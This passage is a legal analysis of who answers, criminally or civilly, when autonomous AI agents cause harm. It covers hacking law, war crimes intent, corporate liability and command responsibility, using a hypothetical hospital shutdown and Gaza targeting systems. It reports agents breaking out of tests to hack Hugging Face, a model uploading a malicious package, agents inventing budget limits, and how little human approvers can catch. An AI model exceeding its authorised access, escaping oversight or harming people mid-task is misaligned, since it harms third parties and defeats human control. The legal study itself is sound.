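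People who gave their agents a lawful task will therefore usually have committed no hacking offence under either law. The gym user's case is less clear, because his assistant had already exceeded the booking limit when he made the second request. Australian federal law also requires intent and knowledge for its basic offence of unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. A prosecutor might have a case if the user realised that the assistant could move him up the list only by removing someone else, but the user lacked the required knowledge if he expected it to ask the gym.

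In versions 2 and 3 of the invented example, the operator intended the intrusion, as Morris did, so the remaining question is how much fault the law requires of the operator regarding the hospital.

### Whether the set-up can prove the mental element

Peterson and Nolette (2025) argue in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* that in many cases the mental element is missing. They imagine a struggling hospital that tells an AI agent to maximise its income without breaking the law. The agent starts using false billing codes, and the government overpays. American health care fraud law requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully", but the staff were at worst careless in failing to notice. Just Security has identified a similar problem for developers. Prosecutors can rarely show that the makers of generative AI intended a criminal use, because the technology is unpredictable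 and has so many lawful uses.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, reply that courts have never been able to look inside a defendant's mind and have always inferred intent from conduct and circumstances. In contract law, someone who deploys a system to make deals supplies the necessary intention by deploying it. Their claim about criminal law is more limited. They reject attributing intent to the AI system, which nobody can meaningfully blame or punish, and look instead at the people who deployed it. In their view, releasing a powerful agent into a high-risk setting without adequate safeguards may be reckless even if nobody foresaw the precise harm.

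Gervais and Nay draw on two experiments. In one, agents that ran into a series of obstacles usually tried another strategy and almost never just repeated a failed command. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated software licences in 100 sessions and made up budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. They argue that deployers who know agents behave like this cannot plausibly call the resulting harm a pure accident.

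The companies' own evidence is more persuasive, because it comes from the systems that caused harm. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Anthropic simulated a faulty exercise like its own. In the simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the malicious package, was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models in roughly 30 per cent. A company that now runs a similar test with internet access will find it hard to claim it was unaware of the risk.

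Prosecutors might also try to prove wilful blindness. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) cites the US Supreme Court's 2011 decision in Global-Tech, under which a defendant is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Merely failing to run a test would not meet that standard, but cancelling one for fear of the result might. The law firm also suggests that, when a user gives vague instructions, a court could ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough to make the user a knowing participant. That goes too far, since a reasonable person could have foreseen an intrusion that the defendant did not actually expect.

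Gervais and Nay are right that the way people set up their agents is evidence of what they knew. If the imaginary hospital's managers had caught the agent inflating bills and left it running, they would be more than careless. But proving recklessness does not prove knowledge, so the argument works best for offences that require only recklessness, such as manslaughter or damage after an intentional break-in. It cannot show that someone running a lawful test intended to access someone else's computer. Gervais and Nay suggest new endangerment offences for people who deploy poorly controlled AI in ways that create unjustifiable risks. On hacking, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) likewise observes that the law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act.

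In June 2026 a US executive order directed prosecutors to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, but it did not change what they have to prove.

### War crimes and the hospital

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets a high standard of fault for crimes tried at the International Criminal Court. Unless another rule provides otherwise, a person is criminally responsible only if they commit the crime with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as the patients' deaths, the person must either mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

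Prosecutors could consider the war crimes of intentionally directing an attack against a hospital and of intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A's officers aimed at a logistics network and expected no harm to patients, so the facts fit neither crime, even if the shutdown counts as an attack.

The result is less certain if an officer knew that the agents might disable a hospital and accepted that risk. Many national legal systems treat this state of mind, which lawyers call *dolus eventualis*, as a form of intent. In 2007 pre-trial judges at the International Criminal Court accepted it in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader. In 2009 different judges rejected it in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, another Congolese leader. In 2014 the Appeals Chamber, ruling on Lubanga's appeal,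 required virtual certainty that the consequence would follow.

The strict reading fits the text better, because Article 30 refers to what "will" occur, not what may. The states that negotiated the Statute also discussed recklessness and left it out of the general rule. Supporters of a broader reading can point to the words "unless otherwise provided" and to the First Additional Protocol, which makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". The Yugoslavia tribunal read that word to include recklessness when it convicted Stanislav Galić, whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. A national court applying the Protocol's standard might therefore convict an officer whom the International Criminal Court would probably acquit.

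Test results could make the line hard to apply. Suppose A's tests showed that the agents disabled a medical network in 30 per cent of operations. An officer who launched one operation would be reckless but far from certain of the harm. If the officer planned ten independent operations, the chance of disabling at least one medical network would be about 97 per cent. It is unclear whether judges would assess each launch separately or the plan as a whole. They should assess the whole plan if one officer designed it, because otherwise the officer could divide a nearly certain harm into ten smaller risks. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive, since the officer did not target a hospital.

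The table shows how the result changes with the operator's state of mind. It assumes that the operator deliberately sent the agents into the logistics network without B's permission, that this intrusion caused the harm to the hospital, that the shutdown counts as an attack, and that both hacking laws apply. The hacking and homicide columns matter mainly for the contractor and the volunteers, because soldiers generally have immunity for lawful acts of war.

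| What the operator thought about the hospital | US hacking law | British hacking law | War crime at the International Criminal Court | Homicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to shut it down | Intentional damage | Causing serious damage | Attacking a hospital | Murder if the operator meant to kill or seriously injure |
| Was practically certain that the agents would shut it down | Probably intentional damage | Causing serious damage | Excessive civilian harm, if the operator knew that harm would follow and it was clearly excessive | Murder in many systems if deaths were also practically certain |
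| Knew of a serious risk to patients and took it | Reckless damage | Causing serious damage | Probably none | Usually manslaughter |
| Should have known of the risk but did not | Damage after an intentional intrusion | Unauthorised access only | None | Manslaughter if the negligence was gross |
| Could not have known | Damage after an intentional intrusion | Unauthorised access only | None | Usually none |

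### Companies with no guilty employee

The International Criminal Court cannot try companies, but many national courts can. American federal law normally makes a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule does not apply if no employee has committed a crime.

Combining what OpenAI's teams knew would not create an intent to enter Hugging Face's systems. One team had seen agents reach the internet in May, and others restarted the tests in July. The American collective knowledge rule treats employees' combined knowledge as the company's, but Peterson and Nolette cite a 2009 appeals court decision against the tobacco company Philip Morris, under which a company's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees.

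Some countries look for fault in the organisation itself. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a court can find that a company authorised or permitted an offence because its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. The court can also assess a company's negligence from its employees' combined conduct. In Britain, the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 applies when the way a company organises its activities causes a death through a gross breach of a duty of care. Senior managers must have played a substantial part in the breach, but prosecutors don't have to prove any manager personally guilty.

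If the contractor in version 2 were prosecuted under a law like the British one, the court would examine its testing, the limits it set on the agents and its decision to ask for only six approvals. The contractor would probably deny owing a duty of care to patients in an enemy hospital, and in wartime it might win that argument.

Peterson and Nolette suggest that legislatures could lower the required fault to negligence, or extend an American doctrine that makes executives strictly liable for minor offences under food and drug law. The doctrine is easier to defend for small penalties than for long prison sentences, because it can punish someone who had no reason to suspect a problem.

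### What civil claims add

A claimant who sues for negligence does not have to show that anyone intended the harm or was aware of the risk, and usually has to prove the case only on the balance of probabilities. Because Hugging Face decided not to sue, its case has not tested how courts would apply these rules to an escaped AI agent. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, told eNCA that some experts favour strict liability for companies whose agents break out and cause damage, while others would ask whether the company was careless. Calo expects foreseeability to be easier to prove in later cases, now that such incidents have happened.

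An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, points out that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. Gervais and Nay would apply the same reasoning to AI agents, so a company would take on more risk by giving its agents more discretion. But employers answer for wrongs committed by another person, and an AI agent is not a person. Until courts accept the analogy, claimants will do better to argue that the company itself was careless in testing, isolating or monitoring its agents.

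Alston & Bird reports that California generally bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously, though they can still deny that they were careless. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for losses of at least 5,000 dollars, but they must prove a violation of the Act, which still requires intentional access. The judges in the Amazon case expressly left other civil claims open.

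The hospital patients' families might sue both the contractor and the model's developer. The negligence claim against the contractor is simpler, because it chose the target, the agents' access and the number of approvals. The developer could be liable if the model was defective. American courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service, which largely ruled out strict product liability, but according to Gervais and Nay they have begun to treat some AI systems as products that can have design defects. The developer would reply that the contractor had used its model for an unlawful intrusion. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that important gaps in liability for AI agents remain, especially for model developers. If the contractor had downloaded an open model, the developer might not even have known that the contractor existed.

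## When a commander answers for what agents did

The head of a cyber unit may never instruct the agents or see an approval request, but can still be criminally liable under command responsibility, which holds superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. The superior need not have ordered or wanted the crimes, and for military commanders carelessness can be enough. The doctrine therefore appeals to lawyers who want someone to answer for accidental harm to a hospital. But courts developed it for soldiers, and lawyers disagree about whether it can cover software.

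### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

In 1945 an American military commission in Manila tried General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had massacred civilians in the Philippines. Vuletić, in *Rethinking Command Responsibility in the Context of Emerging AI Weapons*, calls the judgment a turning point because it held a commander liable for crimes that he had not ordered but had failed to stop. The case also shows the danger of the doctrine. The commission sentenced Yamashita to death even though American attacks had cut many of his communications and, critics say, the prosecution never proved that he knew of the massacres.

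States wrote a more careful rule into the First Additional Protocol of 1977. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their command. Under Article 86, superiors may face criminal or disciplinary responsibility if they knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have led them to conclude there was one, and did not take all feasible measures against it.

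The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a similar rule in the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees. In 2001 its appeals judges held that superiors have "reason to know" of crimes only if information available to them gives them notice. A person counts as a superior if they had the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes, whatever their formal rank. Judges call this ability effective control. The International Court of Justice uses the same phrase for a state's control of an operation, but here it means one person's power over others.

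Article 28 of the Rome Statute holds military commanders to a stricter standard than civilian superiors. It covers a commander who "either knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of the crimes, according to the text in International Law Reports' *Prosecutor v. Bemba*. A civilian superior must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Some national laws are milder. Vuletić notes that Germany and Croatia treat the negligent form as a separate, less serious offence.

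A prosecutor has to prove four elements:

1. The accused was a superior with effective control over subordinates.
2. The subordinates committed a crime or were about to commit one.
3. The superior knew of it or should have known.
4. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities.

Article 28 also requires that the crimes result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control. Judges at the International Criminal Court disagree about whether prosecutors must prove that proper control would probably have prevented the crimes.

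### What the Bemba appeal changed

Jean-Pierre Bemba led the MLC, a Congolese armed movement. In 2002 he sent troops to the Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup. The Court's trial judges convicted him in 2016 for murders, rapes and pillaging by those troops and sentenced him to 18 years. In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority first excluded the criminal acts that the prosecution had added too late, which left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging.

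According to the ICC appeal judgment (2018), Bemba responded to the allegations by setting up an inquiry that led to a court martial, sending two further missions to investigate, and writing to the United Nations. The trial judges found all his measures "limited in mandate, execution, and/or results". Only seven soldiers had stood trial, for looting minor items and small sums, and the judges thought Bemba mainly wanted to protect his movement's image. They listed other steps he could have taken, such as training his troops properly and giving clearer orders.

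The majority rejected this method, holding that a commander need not take every conceivable measure and that comparing a list of hypothetical measures with a list of crimes does not prove unreasonable conduct. Trial judges must identify what the commander should have done in the actual circumstances, given what the commander knew or should have known at the time. *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018) reproduces a passage in which the majority adds that shortfalls in execution alone do not put a commander at fault, because an independent inquiry must be free to do its own work. The Coalition for the ICC's *Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo acquitted by ICC Appeals Chamber* reports that the majority also thought the trial judges had overlooked limitations Bemba faced. The two dissenting judges, whose opinion the ICC (2018) published with the judgment, would have upheld the conviction.

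After Bemba, a prosecutor in the hospital case would have to do more than list the safeguards that the cyber unit lacked. The prosecutor would have to name a specific one, such as a block on the network addresses of B's hospitals, and show that the commander could have ordered it in time. This may be easier with agents than with soldiers, because a technician can change one setting for the whole fleet, and a commander whose agents run on a server in the same building cannot easily argue that distance limited their control.

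### Whether software can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that command responsibility can extend to autonomous cyber weapons. A commander can give such a weapon orders, change its task, watch it, replace it and withdraw it. Like such a weapon, soldiers make their own choices within limits that a system of command sets. The paper finds that most of the ten signs of effective control listed by the Bemba trial judges fit an autonomous cyber weapon.

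On this view, whether a commander has control depends on the facts of each case. A commander controls agents that can enter only certain networks for a limited period, under live supervision and with a working stop command. Control becomes doubtful when the agents act too fast, send back more data than anyone can read, or enter a closed network that the commander cannot reach, as the Stuxnet malware did.

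Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that the signs of control that fit an autonomous weapon fit every other weapon too. An army can redirect, replace or withdraw a howitzer, for example. The remaining signs, such as the power to promote people or represent their ideology, make sense only for human beings. Article 87 of the Protocol refers to members of the armed forces and other "persons" under a commander's control. Delegation in an army also requires each person to take on legal duties along with authority, and a weapon cannot take on duties. In 2019, a UN expert group on autonomous weapons warned against treating such weapons as human.

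AI agents built on language models resemble subordinates more closely than the weapons discussed in this debate. They accept a general goal, divide the work, give one another tasks and report back. But Article 28 refers to "forces" and "subordinates" who commit crimes, and if a court read those words as strictly as Article 22 requires it to read definitions of crimes, it would probably side with Spadaro.

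The control requirement causes a further difficulty, which Buchan and Tsagourias partly concede. They accept that a commander does not control a "rogue" weapon that pursues its own goal outside the framework of command, and so is not liable for what it does. But a weapon that carries out its orders in an unexpected way remains under control. The hospital shutdown is probably the second kind of case, since the agents were still trying to copy the files. If they had abandoned the files and attacked B's banks, the commander would not be liable. The doctrine would then fail when agents strayed furthest from their orders, and a commander could benefit from having kept too little control.

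Buchan and Tsagourias answer that reasonable commanders do not deploy a weapon where they cannot control it. That is a sensible rule about deploying weapons. But if the wrong is the decision to deploy, commanders are responsible for their own conduct, and there is no need to call the weapon a subordinate.

A prosecutor also cannot prove control by showing that nobody else had it. In 2008, appeals judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled on the case of Enver Hadžihasanović, a Bosnian army general whose corps had fought alongside a detachment of foreign volunteers. They held that he could not be shown to control the detachment just because no one else had authority over it, or because his corps might have benefited from its fighting.

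### Whether there is a crime to answer for

Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. Spadaro argues that the subordinate must have committed the crime in full, including its mental element, and that a machine cannot do so. A human operator also commits no crime if the agents acted so independently that the operator lacked the required intent or knowledge. In that case, the operator's superior is not liable under command responsibility either.

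Buchan and Tsagourias offer two answers. The first is that a weapon can have knowledge in a functional sense, because it can register what a target is and predict what will happen to it. The second, which they prefer, is that the prohibited act is enough without a guilty mind. Commanders must step in when they suspect a crime, before anyone has established what the perpetrator was thinking. A commander remains liable even if the soldier who killed civilians escapes punishment because of a mental illness. Spadaro objects that such excuses are exceptional, whereas no machine ever has a guilty mind.

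A more basic problem with relying on the act alone is that, for many war crimes, the intention is what makes the act criminal. A soldier who disables a hospital's network by mistake has not committed the war crime of intentionally attacking a hospital, so the soldier's commander is not liable for failing to prevent one. If an agent made the same mistake, the commander could be liable under the approach Buchan and Tsagourias prefer. In their example, a weapon "directly" targets a civilian network, so they already assume that the weapon aimed at it.

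Their other answer has become more plausible since 2020. Agents now often record their reasoning, as OpenAI's did during the Hugging Face break-in. If the log showed that an agent identified the hospital's network and shut it down to avoid detection, a court would have evidence similar to what it uses to prove a soldier's knowledge. But treating generated text as a state of mind would be a new step for a court, and the text may not accurately describe how the system reached its decision.

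This dispute stems from a disagreement about what the commander is guilty of. Buchan and Tsagourias follow Yugoslavia tribunal judges who saw the offence as neglect of the commander's own duty. Under Article 28, however, a commander is responsible "for" the subordinates' crimes, and Spadaro reports that most judges and scholars read the doctrine that way. Extending the doctrine to machines would be fairer under the neglect theory, because the punishment would match the commander's own failing. But that theory still requires a crime, because the neglected duty is to prevent or punish crimes.

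### What the commander should have known and done

The knowledge element adapts most easily to software. If the agents report each target in advance and then attack one that the report shows to be civilian, Buchan and Tsagourias would infer that the commander knew. They would not infer it from a report that was unintelligible or that arrived nanoseconds before the attack. Under the "should have known" standard, commanders cannot plead technical ignorance or accept the system's output without question. A misidentified network in an exercise, a published report of a defect, or an available update that the unit never installed could each count against them, but a reasonable assessment that turned out to be wrong would not.

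Publicity about the 2026 break-ins may not be enough to put a commander on notice. In the Bagilishema case, the Rwanda tribunal distinguished information about the general situation in the country from information that the accused's own subordinates might commit crimes. News of another organisation's runaway agents resembles information about the general situation. A record of the unit's own agents disabling a medical network in a test would be specific notice.

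The duty to prevent also applies well to agents. Buchan and Tsagourias would require testing before use, limits on place and time, a list of protected targets and the ability to intervene. If a weapon is about to commit a crime in a network that the commander cannot reach, they suggest the commander may have to warn the enemy. Such a warning would expose the whole operation, so after Bemba, judges would have to consider whether it was a reasonable step, though the lives of hospital patients would weigh heavily in its favour.

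A commander's duty to punish is hard to apply to machines. Spadaro argues that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon achieves none of the aims of punishment, and that no prosecutor could take a case against it. Because effective control means the ability to carry out a superior's duties, she concludes that a commander cannot have it over a machine. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the duty to "repress" also means to restrain or hold back, so a commander can meet it by correcting the fault or withdrawing the weapon.

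The stronger argument on this point is that a commander who can switch the agents off meets the case law's requirement of being able to prevent or punish, because switching them off is a way to prevent. But being able to repair an agent does not make it a subordinate, since anyone who uses a dangerous tool should also repair it after an accident.

A unit may also keep the same agents after its commander changes. Suppose the shutdown happened overnight and a new officer took over the next morning. International tribunals have held that commanders are not liable for subordinates' crimes that predate their command. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree and think a successor who learns of past crimes has a duty to deal with them. Even under the tribunals' rule, a successor who relaunched the same agents without correcting the fault would be answerable for any crimes that followed, if the other elements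 were met.

### AI target selection in Gaza

Much of the recent debate concerns systems that recommend targets. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, examine two that Israel reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Gospel suggests buildings to attack. Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, using data such as WhatsApp groups and frequent changes of phone. Neither system fires a weapon, and people approve the targets.

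Most public information about Lavender comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Israeli military disputed their account in April 2024. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

| Figure | What it is said to measure | Where it comes from | How far to rely on it |
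|---|---|---|---|
| 37,000 | Palestinian men whom Lavender initially marked as possible militants | Unnamed officers, through +972 and Local Call | Disputed by the military, and it counts people marked, not people attacked |
| 10 per cent | Share of people marked wrongly | The same reporting | Depends on who counts as a militant, and the cut-off changed |
| 20 seconds | Time analysts often spent on a target | The same reporting | Officers' description of a practice, not a measured average |
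| 25,000 | Deaths in strikes on targets that AI systems identified | Scharf and Bazzy, whose footnote gives no such count | Unsupported |
| More than 125 | Civilians killed in the strike on the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari | The New York Times, April 2025 | A press figure, but for one identifiable strike |

The figure of 25,000 deaths should not be repeated because the footnote does not support it. The footnote gives the number of targets in the first 27 days of the war, more than 12,000, and not the number of deaths. One of its two sources dates from December 2023, when the total death toll was still below 20,000, and the other concerns the overall toll.

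Scharf and Bazzy also write that Lavender's errors led to the targeting of thousands of people with little or no link to Hamas. A 10 per cent error rate would mean that Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of 37,000 people, but no one has published how many of the people it marked were attacked. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako attributes the error rate to hurried approvals. Scharf and Bazzy describe it as the system's own error rate, which more careful analysts might have reduced.

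The Biari strike is more useful to a lawyer than the totals. After failing to find Biari, Israeli forces used an experimental AI tool to analyse his calls and estimate where he was. Commanders approved the strike despite warnings within the military that it would have to destroy several apartment buildings. A court would ask whether the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage and whether the commanders knew it was, just as it would if an informant had supplied the location.

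### Scharf and Bazzy's proposals

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to treat such systems as "digital subordinates" and their users as commanders. They would also treat developers, operators and procurement officers as commanders, because these people shape what the systems recommend. This stretches the doctrine much further than Buchan and Tsagourias would. They would treat an outside programmer as a commander only in very exceptional cases, and would never treat a manufacturer as one. A procurement officer who signed a contract two years ago cannot stop or punish anything today, and the tribunals have held that even substantial influence is not effective control.

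Scharf and Bazzy accept that nobody can discipline software, and would transfer that part of the duty to the people behind it. They also acknowledge that these systems do not decide autonomously. In Gaza, then, the subordinates were analysts and officers, so a court can apply the ordinary doctrine to their commanders without treating Lavender as a subordinate.

Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal treats AI as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people who knowingly rely on it as accessories. The proposal draws on the 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, who helped a Congolese militia that attacked the village of Bogoro. But Katanga assisted a group of people who intended to commit crimes, as the Statute's provision on group crimes requires. A developer whose system helps analysts look for militants is not assisting such a group unless the analysts or their superiors intend to commit crimes.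 Scharf and Bazzy hope their approach would remove the incentive to stay ignorant of how a system works, but an accessory has to know about the crime, so ignorance would still help people avoid liability.

*Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026) proposes a presumption of recklessness against commanders who authorise high-risk targeting systems or fail to prevent their use. Commanders could rebut it by proving they had taken proper care. The presumption would encourage armed forces to test systems and keep records. The International Criminal Court could not adopt it under its present Statute, because Article 67 protects defendants from any reversal of the burden of proof. A national legislature could attempt it for a lesser offence.

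The Court has not ruled on any of this. According to the American Society of International Law, the Court's prosecutor issued a policy in December 2025 affirming that the Statute applies fully to conduct in cyberspace. The ICCBA, an association of lawyers who practise before the Court, had asked that the draft explain how Article 28 works when AI systems play a part in decisions.

### Other ways to hold a commander responsible

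A commander who launches agents with the intent and knowledge that Article 30 requires is a direct perpetrator, even though the agents performed the act. If the evidence proves both direct and command responsibility for the same conduct, judges convict on direct responsibility and treat the commander's position as a reason for a heavier sentence, according to Buchan and Tsagourias.

Commanders also answer for the people who operate the agents, which Spadaro considers the proper use of command responsibility. Superiors should train operators to recognise malfunctions and deactivate the system, obtain reports on how each attack went, and understand the technology well enough to judge whether it can be used lawfully. An unexpected first malfunction may not be anyone's crime, but it puts the operator and the superior on notice. If the operator launches the faulty system again with the required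 state of mind and commits a war crime, the superior who should have stopped it is also liable. The superior may have to withdraw the system until the fault is fixed.

This may explain why Mako argues both that command responsibility "fails" for weapons that operate independently and that it is a key way to hold commanders accountable. The doctrine fails if the weapon has to be the subordinate, but it still works if a human operator committed a crime. Mako's example is a commander who deploys a weapon with serious, foreseeable defects. That is the commander's own decision, and it leads to a conviction only if the commander had the state of mind that the particular war crime requires.

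Armed forces can discipline a commander even when no one else has committed a crime. In October 2015 the crew of an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which they had mistaken for another building, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 service members, with measures including removal from command and letters of reprimand, but brought no criminal charges because it judged the attack unintentional. Discipline can therefore punish negligence that the law of war crimes usually leaves unpunished, but only if the armed forces are willing to act against their own members. The Pentagon punished nobody for an American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

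### The unit's commander and the head of the volunteers

The table applies these routes to the two leaders, assuming that neither personally launched the agents and neither wanted or expected the hospital shutdown.

| Route | Commander of the cyber unit (version 1) | Head of the volunteer group (version 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct perpetrator of a war crime | Not liable | Not liable |
| Command responsibility for the operators | Not liable unless an operator committed a crime | The same, and only if the head had real power over the members |
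| Command responsibility for the agents | Possible only if a court accepts software as a subordinate and dispenses with a human crime | The same, with a weaker argument that the agents are "forces" |
| Discipline | Available if State A is willing | Probably none |
| Prosecution by State B for the intrusion | Probably barred by combatant immunity | Available if the head joined in planning or assisting it |

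In version 1, no operator knew about the hospital, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. If an operator had read a log entry identifying a medical network and deliberately let the agents disable it, the operator may have committed a war crime, provided the shutdown counts as an attack. The commander would then be liable if it were proved that they should have known the operator would do this and failed to take a reasonable measure to stop it, or that they learned of it afterwards and did not refer the case.

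Suppose instead that a prosecutor persuades the Court to treat the agents as subordinates. The commander had some control, because the agents stopped six times for approval. The case would then depend on the unit's tests. If the tests had shown the agents disabling civilian systems, the prosecutor could argue that the commander should have known, and could also name the missing safeguard. If the tests were thorough and showed no such problem, the commander would probably be acquitted even on this broad reading of the doctrine.

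The commander's position worsens once the deaths become known. The sensible steps are to stop every running copy, preserve the logs, tell the hospital how to restore its systems and send the file to independent investigators. Under the Bemba majority's reasoning, the commander would not be at fault merely because the investigators did poor work. Launching again with the same settings would be much harder to defend.

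In version 3, the first question is whether the group's head is a superior at all. Running a chat channel and suggesting targets gives a person influence, but control requires more, such as the power to cut off a member's access, stop an operation or impose sanctions that members obey. The head might control the agents much more firmly than the volunteers, by holding the credentials for the servers the agents run on. That would be enough for Buchan and Tsagourias, but it would also have the odd result that a lone hacker with no followers could become a commander of forces by starting enough software.

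If a court regards the head as a civilian superior, the prosecutor has to prove that the head knew of a crime by the group's members or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated one. Carelessness is not enough, so a head who set up the group casually and never looked at its logs could escape liability where a military officer might not.

State B has a simpler case under its own criminal law, because a head who helped plan the intrusion can face hacking charges without proof of command.

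## How the answers change as human supervision decreases

The hospital shutdown happened at supervision level 2. The agents might have done the same thing with closer supervision or none. A court would then judge the people involved differently, but it would judge State A much the same.

### The same shutdown at four levels

At level 1 the agents have to ask before they switch off a network, so somebody must approve the shutdown unless whoever configured the agents forgot to list shutdowns as consequential. The approver's responsibility depends on what the request said. If it named the hospital, the approver knowingly let the agents disable it, but if it gave only a machine address and the word "disable", the approver didn't know what they were agreeing to.

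At level 3 an officer watches a live log. If the agents spread 6,000 actions over eight hours, a new line appears every 4.8 seconds. The officer probably can't prevent a shutdown that takes two seconds, but patients may not die until hours later. An officer who recognises the hospital's name in time can order the network restored, which the operators at level 2 could not do. At level 4 nobody learns of the shutdown until the morning.

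The table assumes that the courier's delivery was a crime in itself and that the shutdown counts as an attack. For version 2, it also assumes that A ordered the contractor to copy the files and that A's own officials did whatever supervising there was.

| Level | State A, version 1 | State A, version 2 | Innocent agency (the courier) | Ordinary criminal fault (the hospital) | Command responsibility (the hospital) |
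|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: approves every consequential action | A's conduct | A's conduct, because its officials approved the shutdown | Operator responsible, having agreed to pay the courier | Approver, if the request showed that the network was a hospital's | Superior who should have known what the approver would do and failed to act |
| 2: approves stages only | A's conduct | Probably A's conduct, as part of an intrusion it ordered and approved | Operator responsible only if they asked for a courier or a request mentioned one | No war crime; reckless or negligent offences remain possible in versions 2 and 3 | Nobody, because no operator committed a war crime |
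| 3: watches and can stop | A's conduct | Probably A's conduct | As at level 2, though a watcher who let the booking stand may be liable for the omission | Watcher, if they recognised the hospital in time and had a duty to act | Superior, if the watcher committed a crime |
| 4: nobody watches | A's conduct | Arguable, because A chose only the target, the tools and the launch | Operator responsible only if they asked for a courier before the launch | Whoever launched the agents, judged on what they knew beforehand | Nobody, unless the launch was itself a crime |

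Innocent agency is the first doctrine to stop applying, because it requires the operator to have intended the courier's act, and from level 2 downwards the agents can book a courier between two approvals. The doctrine was of little use at any level for the hospital shutdown, because no unwitting person carried it out.

Command responsibility fails at level 2 as well, for a different reason. A superior's liability depends on a subordinate's crime, so if the operator is not liable, neither is the superior. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that at level 4, a system acting at machine speed may also produce no information that could alert a commander before the harm is done.

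Ordinary criminal fault lasts longer as supervision decreases, because some offences require only recklessness or negligence, and prosecutors can look for either at the moment of launch. It also does not decline steadily. An officer at level 3 may see the hospital's name and so be exposed to prosecution, while level 2 exposes nobody.

State responsibility lasts longest as supervision decreases. In version 1 the cyber unit ran the operation at every level of supervision, so attribution is the same in every row, but the rule that A broke changes. If A's officer approved a request naming the hospital, B can say that A aimed at a hospital. At the lower levels B relies on the duty of precaution, and that claim becomes easier as supervision decreases, because A has to explain why nobody was in a position to intervene. A government that takes its officers out of the loop may therefore protect them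 from prosecution while weakening its own defence.

How closely the contractor's own staff or the volunteers watched the agents has no direct effect on whether the shutdown is A's conduct.

### What an approver can know

Six approvals for 6,000 actions is one for every thousand. In one sequence Anthropic described from the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, a person spent two to ten minutes on a stage of the operation. At ten minutes per 1,000 actions, an operator would have 0.6 seconds for each.

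Spot checks can easily miss harmful actions. An operator who reads 50 randomly chosen lines out of 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of seeing any particular line. If the agents needed ten actions to shut down the hospital network, the operator would have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. The operator would still have to realise that the machine address in that line belonged to a hospital.

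A stage approval also permits actions that have not happened yet. The operator who agrees to stage four knows its purpose and can read the record of stage three. If the agents shut down the hospital during stage four, the operator could learn of it from the fifth request at the earliest. In the example, no request mentioned the hospital. If the fifth had, the operator would have been in much the same position as the officer at level 3, too late to prevent the shutdown but perhaps able to reverse it.

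An approver can therefore be said to know the purpose of the stage, the tools the agents have and whatever the request displayed. Some approvers will also know of a general risk, and that risk is larger for those higher in the chain of command. Suppose tests had shown that one action in 100,000 disabled a civilian system, and that failures were independent. The operator who approves one stage accepts a risk of about 1 per cent that at least one civilian system will be disabled. The officer who launches all 6,000 actions accepts a risk of about 6 per cent. A commander who plans fifty such operations accepts a risk of about 95 per cent, even if the commander never approves a request.

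In the Blaškić case, quoted in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice" for criminal responsibility. That should protect the operator with the 1 per cent risk. It protects the commander much less, though a prosecutor would still have to connect the commander's knowledge with the particular crime.

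### How well people catch the errors

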